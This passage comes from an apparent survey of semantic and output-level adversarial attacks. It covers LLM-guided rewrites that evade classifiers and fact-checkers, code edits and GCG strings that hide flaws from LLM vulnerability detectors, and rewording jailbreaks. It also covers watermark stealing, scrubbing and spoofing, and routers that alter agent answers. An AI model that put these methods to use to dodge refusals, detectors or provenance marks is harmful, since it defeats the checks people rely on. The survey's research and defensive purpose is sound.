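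Sultana and colleagues object that fixed rules and sentence templates limit the variety of rewrites. Their own attack uses several language models to explain why the target gave its answer, turn that explanation into instructions, rewrite the text, and score its similarity to the original. In up to eight rounds, the attack got 51.5% of one set of spam messages and 65.5% of false political claims past GPT-4o, at an average cost of seven cents per text.

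The feedback seems to matter. An older method prompts a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, without information about why the target gave its answer. It succeeded on at most about 1% of texts against GPT-4o. Successful rewrites written with GPT-4o also fooled classifiers that had played no part in the attack 68–100% of the time.

Bethany and colleagues gave their adversary much less information, allowing it ten queries per text and returning only "true" or "false". They attacked fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a claim and then compare the claim with that evidence. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the rewriting instructions after each failure. The attack succeeded 20.0–40.3% of the time against three modern systems and 97.0% of the time against an older one that finds evidence by matching words.

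Attacks on single words and characters succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against the modern systems. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because those attacks need confidence scores and so had to run on substitute models. But rewriting has an advantage against a system with several stages, because a rewritten sentence can disrupt both the search for evidence and the comparison with that evidence. Without the model that revises the instructions, the success rate was still 14.6–35.9%, so most of the successes needed no learning from failed attempts.

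### People against a language model

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared human and automated rewriters on the same task. The target classifier, trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones, was 78% accurate. Attackers had to make a true story look invented or an invented story look true, while keeping its meaning and staying within 20 words of its original length. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's answer and confidence after each one.

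In the experiment, 330 people attacked one story each, and the language model Llama 3.3 also made 330 attacks. Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. A separate group of 349 people judged whether each rewrite followed from a short summary of the original. After exclusions for inattention, wrong length and lost meaning, 501 attacks remained, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

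| Rewriter | Lies that passed as true | True stories that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

The people changed the stories differently depending on the goal. To make a story seem invented, they removed perceptual detail and added words about thinking, in line with psychological theories of lying. The model added signs of truthfulness whether the goal was to make a story seem true or invented.

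Plain rewriting accounts for part of the attack's success. When Pfründer and colleagues asked the model to paraphrase without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true. With the deceptive instruction, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. The classifier's confidence would probably have dropped for some stories after any rewording, because the experiment had selected stories with unusually high confidence. Even so, a classifier like this could judge a liar truthful when they had only used a chatbot to improve their writing.

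The experiment used one classifier and one language model from 2024, so the 4.2% is weak evidence that language models in general can't make the truth sound like a lie. The experiment does show that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on which wrong answer the adversary wants.

### Programs that do the same thing

Program code has a clearer counterpart to sameness of meaning. Two programs *P* and *P*′ are functionally equivalent if they behave the same way on every input. That is, *P*′(*i*) = *P*(*i*) for every input *i*, where the result includes everything that someone running the program could observe. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition.

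| Change | Original | Equivalent version |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | total = price + tax | k = price + tax, with "total" replaced everywhere else too |
| Add dead code | (nothing) | a block that runs only if 1 = 2 |
| Reorder statements | a = 1, then b = 2 | b = 2, then a = 1 |

Reordering is safe only if neither statement depends on the other. If the second line were "b = a", swapping the lines would change the result. Small details can also break equivalence. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test for models that repair programs, lists eight "semantics-preserving" changes, including swapping the two sides of an equality test and replacing one kind of loop with another. The list also includes adding a line that prints the word "log", which changes the program's output and so fails the strict definition.

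It is easier to check that two programs behave the same way than that two sentences mean the same thing, because a programming language defines what each statement does and a computer can run both programs. For a simple change such as renaming, a tool can find every use of the name and guarantee that the behaviour stays the same. But no general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, so larger rewrites need testing.

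In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran each program's own tests on the rewritten version. They also spent 48 hours automatically generating inputs for the original and compared the two versions' outputs on those inputs. A single different output shows that the versions aren't equivalent, though passing these tests doesn't prove that they are. With a paraphrase, two careful readers may disagree about whether the meaning has changed.

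### Hiding flaws from models that look for them

Software companies and attackers both use language models to find vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider misuse a program. Zhu et al. and Tian et al. tested a way for software owners to defend their programs by attacking these models. The owners rewrite the code without changing what it does, which could hide flaws from attackers' models until the owners find and fix them.

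Zhu and colleagues noticed that AI agents often found a flaw in one version of a program but missed the same flaw in the next. In one networking library, an agent missed a flaw after a developer moved some code into a helper function, which put two related function calls in separate files. Zhu and colleagues collected such ordinary edits from about 2,000 past changes to C and C++ programs and had a language model apply 21 common kinds to other programs. They confirmed, by running a known exploit, that each rewritten program still had its original flaw.

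Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate at finding the flaw fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in its coding agent Codex, the rate fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Standard test edits, such as renaming variables and adding dead code, reduced the nine-combination average only to 26.9%.

Zhu and colleagues also let this agent try to undo the edits before looking for the flaw, with four times the budget of the search. When it knew which edit they had applied, its success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points on the standard edits but by only 3.5 points on the ordinary ones. Unlike a renamed variable, a helper function has nothing that marks it as a disguise. In 80% of the failures they examined, the agent submitted an exploit that didn't work and stopped, which helps explain why a bigger budget for the search didn't close the gap either.

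To find misleading edits, Tian and colleagues had a language model alter programs with known flaws, ran a detection agent on each version, and turned the edits that misled it into reusable rules. One such edit adds code that makes a cleaned copy of an input but never uses it, so the agent may treat the flaw as fixed.

They tested the rules on 40 JavaScript applications with recently disclosed flaws. Anthropic's Claude Code found all 40 flaws in the original programs but only 45% of them after the rewriting, and each of the four agents found 52.0–60.7% fewer flaws. The rewritten programs took 11% longer to run and were 37% larger, but they passed all 10,062 of the applications' own tests, and every exploit still worked. A rival method that also used a language model passed only 68.5% of the tests and broke seven of the 40 exploits. Without such checks, a rewrite that broke an exploit could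 be mistaken for one that hid the flaw.

An attacker could also use equivalent rewrites to get vulnerable code past an automated reviewer. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested this in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, using 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions and six detectors. They put adversarial strings in places that don't affect what the program does, such as comments, variable names and blocks that never run. For five of the six detectors, at least one of the edits hid 87% or more of the flaws the detector had found. For the sixth, GPT-5-mini, the figure was 44%.

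Sun and colleagues optimized the strings with GCG, the gradient method used for jailbreak strings. Random text in comments hid 13.2% of one detector's findings, while an optimized string hid 91.5%. The edits preserve the program's function, as a semantic-level attack must, but they succeed through strange tokens, like an input-level attack. A human reviewer would probably notice them.

### Changing what a picture shows

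An adversary who wants to change the content of an image, rather than its pixels, can use a generative model with adjustable attributes. Given a photograph of a face *x* and a list of settings *a*, the model *G* produces an altered photograph *G*(*x*, *a*). One setting might add glasses, and another might make the person look older. The adversary looks for the settings that most increase the classifier's loss:

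maximize *L*(θ, *G*(*x*, *a*), *y*) over all allowed settings *a*.

With white-box access, the adversary can backpropagate through the classifier and then through *G* to find how to adjust each setting. The search covers only a few numbers instead of the many thousands in an image, but a small change in a setting can alter much of the picture.

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier that labelled faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. For comparison, they tried ten random settings on each of the 500 faces and kept the most damaging one.

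| Attributes changed | Accuracy after search | Accuracy after random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Glasses, chubbiness and pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1% | 81% |

The classifier could handle most older faces and most faces with glasses, so ordinary testing on varied photographs might not have revealed the weakness. The search found the particular settings the classifier couldn't handle, and more attributes gave the adversary more ways to succeed.

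The results depend heavily on the generative model. With a different model and five attributes, accuracy was still 70.4% after the search, but random settings reduced it to 32.8%. Those attributes included a moustache, which could also change how people would label the face.

For pose and lighting, the adversary can replace *G* with a program that draws a three-dimensional scene, then adjust the camera angle, the position of the object, and the direction and brightness of the light. This requires a digital model of the scene. A cruder method, trying many combinations of rotations and shifts of the flat image, reduced the accuracy of Joshi and colleagues' classifier to 41%. Weather and camera position also vary without any adversary, so a driverless car may encounter the same failures by accident.

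### Rewording a request that a model would refuse

Developers can't include every phrasing of a harmful request when they train a chatbot to refuse it. Researchers have got past refusals by changing the style of a request or putting it in the past tense. Rewording may change the meaning slightly, since a question about how people once did something isn't literally a request for instructions, but the answer can still give the adversary the same information.

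Models differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks that work through the meaning of a request rather than through strange strings. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), these jailbreaks succeeded in about 13% of conversations on average when no defence was added. Nearly all of the successes were against two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 (24%) and IBM's Granite (56%), so the average hides both their serious weakness and the near-complete resistance of the others.

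### Why filters for odd text miss fluent rewrites

Some defences look for text that seems unnatural. They usually measure its perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ ln *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens) ),

where *n* is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A string of unrelated tokens with probabilities around 1/5,000 has a perplexity of about 5,000. This makes strings like those from GCG easy to spot, but a language model's rewrite consists of words that language models find likely.

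Sultana and colleagues set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of genuine texts, and it missed 77–100% of their rewrites. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the filter would flag more genuine texts along with the rewrites. They also asked a language model to identify manipulated text. It caught every planted instruction in their comparison but missed at least 92% of the rewrites and flagged up to 32% of genuine texts.

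### Training, normalizing and comparing answers

Developers can add paraphrases to a classifier's training data, each with the label of the original. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) proposes this for detectors of AI-written text, so that they rely less on surface features. The paper keeps the original label on the grounds that rewording a document afterwards doesn't change how much AI contributed to writing it.

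Training a model on one kind of rewrite can leave it vulnerable to others, or even make it more vulnerable to them. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on examples of all their edits and then attacked it again with new strings. Attacks that used strings in comments succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 42.0%, but attacks that renamed variables succeeded 89.6% of the time, up from 43.5%. The detector also found fewer flaws in unaltered code, 24.7% instead of 31.0%. For text, Pfründer and colleagues found differences between human and automated rewriting, which suggest that a classifier trained only on a language model's paraphrases may remain vulnerable to human ones.

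Another defence is to normalize the input during preprocessing. For code, deleting all comments stops attacks that depend on them but leaves renamed variables and dead code in place. For text, the usual method is to paraphrase every message. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, this undid 14–40% of successful attacks using spam, but at most 8% of those using hateful or toxic posts. The paraphrasing model tends to soften hateful language, which makes it even harder for the classifier to recognize.

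Paraphrasing requests to defend against jailbreaks can make the attacks more successful. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a defence that rewords each request and runs the model on every version. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 32% for Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% for Granite. A faithful paraphrase preserves the harmful request and sometimes puts it in words that the model has not learned to refuse.

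A narrower kind of normalization works better. Bethany and colleagues examined their successful rewrites and found that many used complicated sentences and hedged claims. A defence that targeted these patterns reduced the attack's success rate by up to 65%. The reduction may be smaller against an adaptive attack, which could use other patterns.

A consistency check runs the model on several versions of an input and compares the outputs. It can expose an attack that depends on exact wording, because small changes are likely to break the attack. Sun and colleagues ran detectors on five copies of each program with randomly renamed variables and took a majority vote. This takes five times the computation, and it reduced the success rate of their variable-name attack by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points.

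The check is even less informative if the attack depends on meaning. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, the seven versions of a request tended to be all refused or all answered. Seven refusals would have been good evidence of safety if the outcomes were independent, because a model that refused only half of all rewordings would then refuse seven in a row less than 1% of the time.

A system can also use evidence unaffected by rewording. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared a classifier based on the text of social media posts with one based on account behaviour, using AUC, the probability that a random bot gets a more suspicious score than a random person. Changing the bots' links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters to match human habits lowered the text classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. The behaviour classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 because it used none of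 the text.

The changes in that test were much simpler than a full rewrite by a language model, which might have reduced the text classifier's performance more. The bank could similarly check who sent a message and where the new account is, but a new sender has little history to check, and a patient fraudster can build one.

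## Output-level attacks on marks of origin in generated content

A student asks a chatbot for an essay and hands it in as their own work. The student wants to hide the essay's origin, which the teacher may try to establish with a detector. This attack doesn't involve any mistake by the chatbot. Because the essay is already finished, the student can alter it on any computer without further access to the chatbot.

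Other adversaries try to make a detector attribute content to a model that did not produce it. For example, someone with a grudge against an AI company could write something vile and try to have it attributed to the company's model.

Some detectors judge from the writing alone whether a machine produced it. Others look for a watermark that the model's developer added on purpose.

### Judging origin from style

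A classifier of machine-written text learns from examples written by people and by models. It needs no help from a model's developer, but it shares the weaknesses of other text classifiers, so a paraphrase can change its answer. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) point out in *MarkMyWords* that it also needs updating whenever the language models change. Its mistakes can harm innocent writers. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) cite research in *Watermarks in the Sand* that found several detectors biased against non-native writers of English. They also cite a 2023 statement by OpenAI that such detectors don't work.

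Detecting machine-written text gets harder as language models write more like people, even for the best possible classifier. Suppose that for any set of texts, the probability that a model writes one of them differs from the probability that a person does by at most *d*. The texts that a classifier flags are one such set, so the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most *d*. If *d* is 0.2 and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it catches at most 21% of machine texts. Longer texts usually have a larger *d*, because small differences in style add up.

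A developer has more information to work with. It could keep a copy of everything its model writes and look up suspicious texts, or it could measure how well the model predicts each token of a text. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, objects that the second method would flag too many people who write like the model, and that running every model on every text would be too expensive. A watermark avoids the limit set by *d* because it depends on a secret key. Marked text can look ordinary to anyone without the key and still match the key far better than chance.

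### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the best-known text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, a program combines the secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share *g* of the tokens, and a red list. The program adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token, and the model then picks as usual.

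With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*² ≈ 7.4. If *g* is 0.25 and all tokens are equally likely before the bonus, the chance of a green one rises from 25% to 71%. If the model is 99% sure of a token that happens to be red, the chance of a green one rises only from 1% to 7%. Predictable text therefore carries little of the signal. A stricter version, which *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) also describes, bans red tokens altogether. This strengthens the signal but forces the model to pick an unsuitable word wherever the only suitable one is red.

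The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens, *G*, among all *T* tokens. In unmarked text each token has a chance *g* of being green, so the expected count is *gT*. The detector then applies what *BiMark* (2025) identifies as a standard test for a proportion, which measures the excess in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*T* *g* (1 − *g*)).

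Suppose a 200-token text has 110 green tokens and *g* is 0.25. Chance would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so *z* is 9.8. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag this text. About 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would also exceed the threshold.

Now suppose a rewrite leaves 30% of the tokens with their old colour, while the rest turn out green or red by chance. The green count falls to about

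0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 200 × 0.25 = 68,

and *z* falls to 2.9, below the threshold. In general, if a share *s* of the tokens keeps its colour, *z* shrinks to about *s* times its old value. To escape detection here, the adversary has to get *s* below 41%.

Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts because *z* grows with the square root of the length. At 1,000 tokens and the same rates, the rewritten text has 340 green tokens, compared with 250 expected by chance. This gives a *z* of about 6.6, so the detector still flags the text. On average, this rewrite evades detection only for texts shorter than about 370 tokens.

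Replacing a token also changes the green list for the token after it. If the adversary replaces 45% of the tokens at random, only about 30% (0.55²) of the original tokens remain and still follow their original predecessor. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a variant that uses the same green list at every position, where the adversary would have to replace 70% of the tokens to do the same damage. However, anyone trying to work out this variant's watermark has only one list to learn.

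When watermarked documents are rare, even a good detector's alarms are unreliable. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, consider a million documents of which 0.1% carry a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others raises 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A threshold of *z* = 4 would cut the false alarms to about 32, but it would also let an adversary stop altering a marked text sooner than with a lower threshold.

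### Stealing, scrubbing and spoofing

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on text watermarks into three kinds by their goal. None of them requires the secret key or the model's parameters.

| Attack | Goal | What the adversary needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing | Learn about the watermark, such as which tokens it favours | Many marked texts or many queries to the model |
| Scrubbing | Make marked text pass as unmarked | A marked text and a way to rewrite it |
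| Spoofing | Make other text pass as marked | Usually, information from stealing |

Most scrubbers reword a text while trying to keep its meaning, so scrubbing also resembles a semantic-level attack.

A watermark makes some tokens unusually common after certain others, so a thief can steal it by comparing how often tokens follow one another in marked and ordinary text. If "swift" follows "the" three times as often in the marked text, it is probably on the green list for "the", the list of tokens the watermark favours there. The thief doesn't know how many earlier tokens affect the green list, or which ones. The attack in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps separate statistics for each possible combination of earlier tokens, eight in all if there are three tokens, and chooses the most useful set at each step. The thief then adds the stolen preferences to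 another model's logits to spoof the watermark, or subtracts them to scrub it.

The attacker in these experiments had 10,000 marked texts and no access to the detector. Rewriting with DIPPER, a paraphrase network, lowered the detector's AUC (here its chance of scoring a marked text above an unmarked one) to between 0.67 and 0.80 for three watermarks. Also using the stolen token preferences lowered it to between 0.37 and 0.55, no better than chance. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the attack left fewer favoured tokens than ordinary text has, which a detector could also look for.

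Spoofing was harder. At a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked text as watermarked, the detector flagged 36–48% of texts forged to match a green-list watermark, compared with 6–19% for an earlier attack.

A simpler forgery, which doesn't require stealing the watermark, is to insert the word "not" into a genuinely marked text. In the 200-token example this affects the colour of at most two tokens, so *z* stays above 9 and the detector attributes the reversed statement to the model. A watermark that survives heavy editing makes this problem worse, because an adversary can change more of the text without losing the mark.

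Developers can limit watermark stealing by changing the key regularly, as Piet and colleagues suggest, because the thief then has to collect new texts. But the detector has to try all the old keys to recognize texts marked with them. With 1,000 keys and a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 for each, about 3% of unmarked texts would match at least one key.

Access to the detector also helps adversaries, who can keep editing the text until the detector stops flagging it. Piet and colleagues recommend limiting the number of queries and returning only "watermarked" or "not watermarked", without the score.

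### Removing the mark without ruining the text

An attack can remove a watermark by turning the text into gibberish, so Li and colleagues measured both watermark removal and text quality. They tested five scrubbing attacks on six watermarks, using three small open models and 100 prompts from each of three collections, which gave 26,096 rewritten texts. They aimed to have the detectors wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. Prometheus, a language model that grades writing, scored each rewrite from 1 to 5.

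The table gives averages for C4, a collection of web text. The scrubbers are in order of how many marks they removed.

| Scrubber | Method | Marks removed | Removed, with quality of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRA | Rewrites passages that another model finds surprising | 90% | 51% |
| LLMP | Has a language model rewrite the whole text | 87% | 69% |
| SA | Edits tokens using the marked model's probabilities | 85% | 29% |
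| DIPPER | Uses a paraphrase network | 82% | 59% |
| RW | Makes many small random edits and checks quality | 79% | 36% |

The first percentage covers only texts that the detector recognized before the attack, while the second covers all of them. Part of the drop therefore comes from texts whose watermark was already too weak to detect. Results for Google's SynthID-Text watermark show that quality matters even when only detected texts are counted. On two of the models, SA removed the mark from 186 of 191 detected texts, but only 49 of the results were good enough. LLMP removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 were good enough.

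SA had more access than the other scrubbers because it used the marked model's token probabilities, but it produced the fewest usable texts. Editing token by token probably leaves awkward combinations that a full rewrite avoids. LLMP also had the highest average when Li and colleagues required a quality score of 4. No human raters checked the scores, but the researchers screened the outputs and found 254 that were empty, unrelated to the original or otherwise invalid. LLMP still came first when they counted these as failures.

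Stealing information about the watermark first did little to improve scrubbing. Of five methods that did this against a green-list watermark, the best beat the strongest ordinary scrubber in two of four settings and did slightly worse in the other two. The other four were worse in every setting. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* had found a large benefit over using DIPPER alone, but it measured this by AUC, which does not account for text quality.

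Spoofing success depended heavily on what information the adversary stole and how they obtained it. The DE-MARK attack used about 20,000 queries and the marked model's token probabilities. The detector accepted 98–100% of its forgeries, although it recognized only 56–80% of genuine marked texts. A forger can favour green tokens more heavily than a developer who has to protect the quality of every answer. Only 47–64% of the forgeries were both accepted and sufficiently well written. Another attack, which learned from a prepared collection of 30,000 texts, had at most 1% of its forgeries accepted.

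### A watermark in everyday use

Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required developers to mark AI-generated text. Anthropic was the first major lab to do so, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. Its Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, which compares candidate tokens in pairs and picks the winners with a function that depends on the key and the preceding tokens, rather than adding a bonus to a fixed share of tokens. The detector checks whether a text's tokens score unusually high on that function.

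Tools for removing Anthropic's AI watermark appeared within days. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one had passed 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though popularity is poor evidence that a tool works. *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (SC Media, 2026) explains that many only strip metadata or hidden characters, and the developer of one tool admitted that it could not yet remove the signal in the word choices. Claude's text watermark uses no hidden characters, according to *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Android Authority, 2026).

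Some users may avoid the watermark without any tool. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older models may not mark text reliably if the user changes the settings that control how the model chooses tokens.

Without the key, it is hard even to establish that a model uses a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test prompts the model to write a sentence ending in a run of digits and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruit. If the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the same digits should favour the same word regardless of the rest of the sentence. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark.

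The test may have examined tokens that carried no watermark, in which case collecting more answers wouldn't have helped. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred. If it also counts occurrences in the prompt, a model that copies digits from the prompt will choose its next word without the watermark. When Desyatirikov built this feature into a watermark on an open model, the test's score fell from 9 to 1, the same as for the model with no watermark.

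In a second test, the model assembled the digits itself. The probability of Fable's preferred word varied by 0.57 depending on the last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that had no text watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the digit, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also varied by 0.59. The planned test was therefore inconclusive. Later evidence makes a watermark more likely. After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them showed the same pattern as Fable, without any refusals.

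### Regenerating an image

Images have more room for a watermark than text does because people overlook small changes to pixels. A typical image watermark is a faint pattern that encodes a message for a decoder to read. Developers train some watermarking systems to survive noise, resizing and compression.

Ni, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks*, attack these watermarks with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They first add noise to the marked image *x*:

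*x*′ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · noise,

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise. It can rebuild a face or a tree because it has learned what they look like, but it has no reason to rebuild the watermark's pattern, so it fills in ordinary detail instead. A smaller *a* destroys more of the watermark and also more of the original picture.

Ni and colleagues report that passing watermarked images through a diffusion model lowered detection of two watermarks, StegaStamp and TrustMark, to below 5%, compared with 30–50% after strong noise or compression. A version that used the watermark's own decoder to guide the diffusion model brought detection of a third watermark, VINE, close to zero, but an outside attacker usually can't access the decoder. The attack depends on the watermark being in the image's fine detail. A watermark tied to what the picture shows could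 survive, because the diffusion model is meant to preserve that content.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues call a watermark strong if an adversary with limited computing power can't remove it without making the content significantly worse. They prove that no watermark can be strong if two assumptions hold. They start by observing that an adversary often doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the marked text. A student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade, so a different essay on the same topic will do.

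The first assumption is that the adversary can tell whether an altered response answers the prompt at least as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues argue that the marked model could make this judgment itself, since checking an answer is generally easier than writing one.

The second is that the adversary can make random edits that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of such edits can turn the original into almost any other good response. A small open model that fills in a few missing words at a time can make these edits.

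The adversary repeatedly edits the watermarked text, rejecting any edit that makes it worse than the original. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all the good responses. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of those, so the result will very likely pass as unmarked. The adversary doesn't need to know the key or even the kind of watermark.

Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on text from Llama 2 with three watermarks. The average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the version with a fixed list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third method. GPT-4 compared the attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, and the averages were between −0.09 and −0.07. These quality scores cover only texts on which the attack succeeded.

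The second assumption is easier to doubt than the first. If a prompt has only a few good answers and they are very different from each other, small edits won't lead from one to the next. But a watermark is hidden in the model's choices among acceptable answers, so such prompts also leave little room for one, and a prompt with only one correct answer leaves none.

A proof that enough edits will work is also weak evidence of how well a practical attack performs. RW in the *MarkSec* table implements this attack with up to 200 steps per text. It removed 79% of the marks but produced acceptable text only 36% of the time, far less often than a single rewrite by a language model did. The proof covers watermarks that nobody has invented yet, but an adversary has easier ways to remove the existing ones.

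Some adversaries need to preserve the meaning. A propagandist wants a particular false claim to survive, so an equally well-written article about something else is useless to them. The judge of quality can include this requirement, but doing so leaves fewer acceptable texts and makes the second assumption harder to meet.

In 2023, Piet and colleagues objected on more practical grounds that a student who cheats to save time won't carry out a sophisticated attack. They found that paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed only half the marks made by the best method they tested. Their objection is weaker now, because one request to a language model removed most marks in Li and colleagues' tests. The student needs an unmarked model for the rewrite, because a marked one would add its own watermark, but unmarked open models are available.

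Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks can help developers keep generated text out of training data, trace exact copies, and make large-scale deception more expensive. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a post about the research, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) predict that the two assumptions will become easier to meet as models improve, since better models can judge and edit more reliably.

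### Watermarks in the meaning

Paraphrasing removes a green-list watermark because the signal is in the exact tokens. Semantic watermarks put the signal in the meaning, which a paraphrase is supposed to keep. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) sorts the vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar meanings. The key and the clusters of the preceding tokens influence which cluster the next token comes from, and the detector counts how often the text matches this pattern. If an adversary changes "big" to "large", the new word is probably in the same cluster, in which case the match survives and later tokens are unaffected.

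Ai and He also proved a limit on watermarks that must survive every change within a cluster of meaning. Here the clusters contain whole texts. Suppose the watermark leaves the model's overall probabilities unchanged, and the detector may wrongly flag at most a share α of human texts. If the model's answer falls in cluster *k* with probability *P*(*k*), even the best detector misses at least

Σₖ max(*P*(*k*) − α, 0)

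of the marked texts. With α = 0.01 and 200 equally likely clusters, the minimum is zero. With ten equally likely clusters it is 10 × (0.1 − 0.01), or 90%. Larger clusters let the watermark survive more extensive rewriting, but they also leave the model fewer different meanings to choose from. If a prompt allows only one meaning, the detector misses 99% of marked texts.

*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a semantic watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in flexible order instead of from left to right. An encoder turns each stretch of text into a vector, or list of numbers, and the key determines a set of directions to compare it with. While the model is writing, DenMark tries several partial changes, temporarily completes the text for each, and keeps the change whose vector points most strongly in the key's directions. The detector measures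 the same alignment and tries different ways of dividing the text, because a rewrite can move the boundaries between stretches.

The DenMark watermark was compared with four others across four models, three datasets and four kinds of rewriting, including compression and expansion. It detected the highest share of marked texts in 46 of the 48 combinations.

These results are consistent with the impossibility proof, because semantic watermarks resist rewrites that keep the meaning, while the adversary in the proof is allowed to change it. The student can still replace the essay with a different one of equal quality. The propagandist has a harder task because the text must keep its claim, which may carry part of the watermark.

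The extra protection takes more computation, since the developer has to run an encoder or generate text that it then discards. Many semantic detectors also depend on the encoder used to create the watermark. As Phan and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to check old texts has to keep the right version of the encoder along with the key.

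## Output-level attacks on answers in transit

In an output integrity attack, which OWASP lists as ML09:2023, an adversary changes a model's output before it reaches the person or program waiting for it. The altered verdict in the bank example was one. An adversary who removes a watermark, by contrast, usually wants to keep the content and hide where it came from.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to diagnose diseases from scans. The model correctly reports pneumonia, but an attacker who can edit the results database changes the report to "no abnormality", and the doctor sends the patient home.

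Many users of language models voluntarily give an outside company access to their answers by connecting through an API router. Getting the same access to a hospital's database usually takes a break-in or a dishonest employee.

### How a router comes to hold every answer

Language-model providers sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program, the client, send requests and receive answers. An API router, also called a relay, sits between the client and the provider. With one router account, the customer can use models from many providers, switch to another when one fails, and often pay less. People also use routers in regions where providers restrict direct access.

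Without a router, the client opens an encrypted connection to the provider, and nobody in between can read or change what passes through it. A client that uses a router has the router's address in its settings instead, so its encrypted connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request and forwards it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. It also decrypts the provider's answer and holds it in plain text before encrypting it again for the client. The router's operator can therefore read or change the answer without breaking any encryption, and both connections still look secure to the client and the provider.

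Routers also buy access from each other. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a request that goes from a reseller to a larger reseller, then to the routing company OpenRouter, and finally to the company that runs the model. Each intermediary can read and change the answer, but the customer chose only the first.

Most agents allow this arrangement. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. A custom connection made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users set one up. This count measures what the software permits, so the share of users who rely on an untrusted router could be much smaller.

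### Changing what an agent does

A chatbot's answer is text for a person to read, but an agent's answer can also contain a tool call, a structured instruction that the client carries out. Suppose a user asks an assistant to put a dentist appointment in their calendar for Tuesday at 10:00.

| Part of the answer | Content | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "I'm adding the dentist on Tuesday at 10:00." | Shows it to the user |
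| Tool call | Create event: dentist, Tuesday, 10:00 | Adds the event to the calendar |

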